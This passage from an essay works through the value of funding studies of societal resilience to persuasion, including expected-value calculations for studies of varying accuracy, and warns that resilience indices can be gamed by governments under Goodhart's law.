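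Real studies make mistakes, so suppose a study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the program works. It will report success in 44 percent of cases: 32 percent in which the program works (0.40 × 0.80) and 12 percent in which it doesn't (0.60 × 0.20). After a report of success, the chance that the program works is 32/44, or about 73 percent, so resilience is the better choice, with an average of $218 million. After a report of failure, the chance is only 14 percent, so the funder should choose the chokepoint. The overall average is $180 million (0.32 × 300 + 0.56 × 150), so the study is worth $30 million.

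| How often the study is right | Average harm prevented | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $210 million | $60 million |
| 90% | $195 million | $45 million |
| 80% | $180 million | $30 million |
| 70% | $165 million | $15 million |
| 60% | $150 million | nothing |

If the study is right 60 percent of the time, a favorable result raises the program's chance of working to only 50 percent, where the two programs are equally good. The study is then worthless for choosing between them, even though it is right more often than a coin toss.

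A misleading study can be worse than no study. Suppose researchers test a course using only false claims. The test would pass 80 percent of courses that work, but also 60 percent of useless ones, because those teach pupils to reject everything. After a favorable result, the course would have only a 47 percent chance of working, too low to justify the switch. A funder who trusted the result and switched anyway would prevent $144 million of harm on average, $6 million less than if they had ignored the study.

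Waiting for the 80 percent study could also mean that either program prevents less harm. If each prevented a tenth less, the average would drop from $180 million to $162 million, and the study would be worth at most $12 million. If each prevented a fifth less, the funder should skip the study. Without any loss from delay, the study could be worth $150 million to a group of five funders in similar countries if they faced the same choice and the result applied to all of them. No single funder should pay more than $30 million for it, so they would do better to share the cost.

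The Active Site trial shows what paying for evidence can achieve. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results and seeing each other's predictions, their estimates of the outbreak risk fell within a much narrower range. But the median moved only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and 30 of the 65 didn't change their estimate. Greater agreement is useful, but in the example's terms, the trial was valuable to a funder only if the new figure could change a grant.

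Research on resilience might start with two recent proposals. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining an outcome first, then tracing how harm would occur to find conditions that might affect that outcome. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts this framework to measure what AI companies contribute, partly to keep "societal resilience" from becoming "an empty buzzword". Without further testing, either could produce another list of plausible conditions, like the existing country indexes.

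Some evidence would cost very little to gather. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments evaluating a policy to consider what they could learn from it. A ministry that can't train every teacher at once could draw lots to decide which schools get a new course first, then compare their pupils with pupils at the schools still waiting.

### When a resilience index becomes a target

If a better index existed and governments received money or praise for raising their scores, they could do so without making anyone harder to manipulate, as we would expect from Goodhart's law. If the index rewarded trust in public institutions, a government could raise its score by closing critical newspapers. Fewer people would hear accusations against officials, and those who still distrusted the government might be afraid to tell a pollster. If the index rewarded the rejection of false claims, schools could teach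 pupils to disbelieve anything from an unofficial source.

A government that did both might get these results, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that people reject | 60 | 80 |
| Trust in official statements | 50 | 70 |
| True reports of government wrongdoing that people accept | 70 | 40 |
| Average | 60 | 63 |

The third indicator shows the damage, but the average still rises. Using several indicators therefore helps only if evaluators publish each one separately and treat a sharp fall in any of them as a warning, however much the others improve.

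People will also disagree about how much each indicator should count. *Holding Accountability to Account* describes an early case of this with city parks. School board members valued parks mostly for recreation, while public works administrators wanted green space to reduce density, so no single score could satisfy both. For resilience to persuasion, a health ministry might care most that people believe its vaccine advice, while a journalist might care most that they doubt a minister who is lying.

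The measurers should not depend on the government for money or permission. A group of universities in several countries could choose the claims, keep them secret until the survey was over, and include true claims that embarrass the government as well as false ones that flatter it. Respondents would need to know that officials could never see their answers. In a country where respondents wouldn't believe this, the measurers should not publish a trust score.

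The last safeguard is to attach no reward to any single score, which means giving up some power to steer. A brief from the Center for Global Development quotes a World Bank executive director who told a researcher, "I know that when I set targets, I don't get what I want", but who saw no other way to steer the institution. Sending extra money to the countries with the lowest scores would reward governments for keeping their scores low. A funder could instead pay for specific work, such as an independent fact-checking desk, and send someone to investigate any sudden change in a country's score, up or down.
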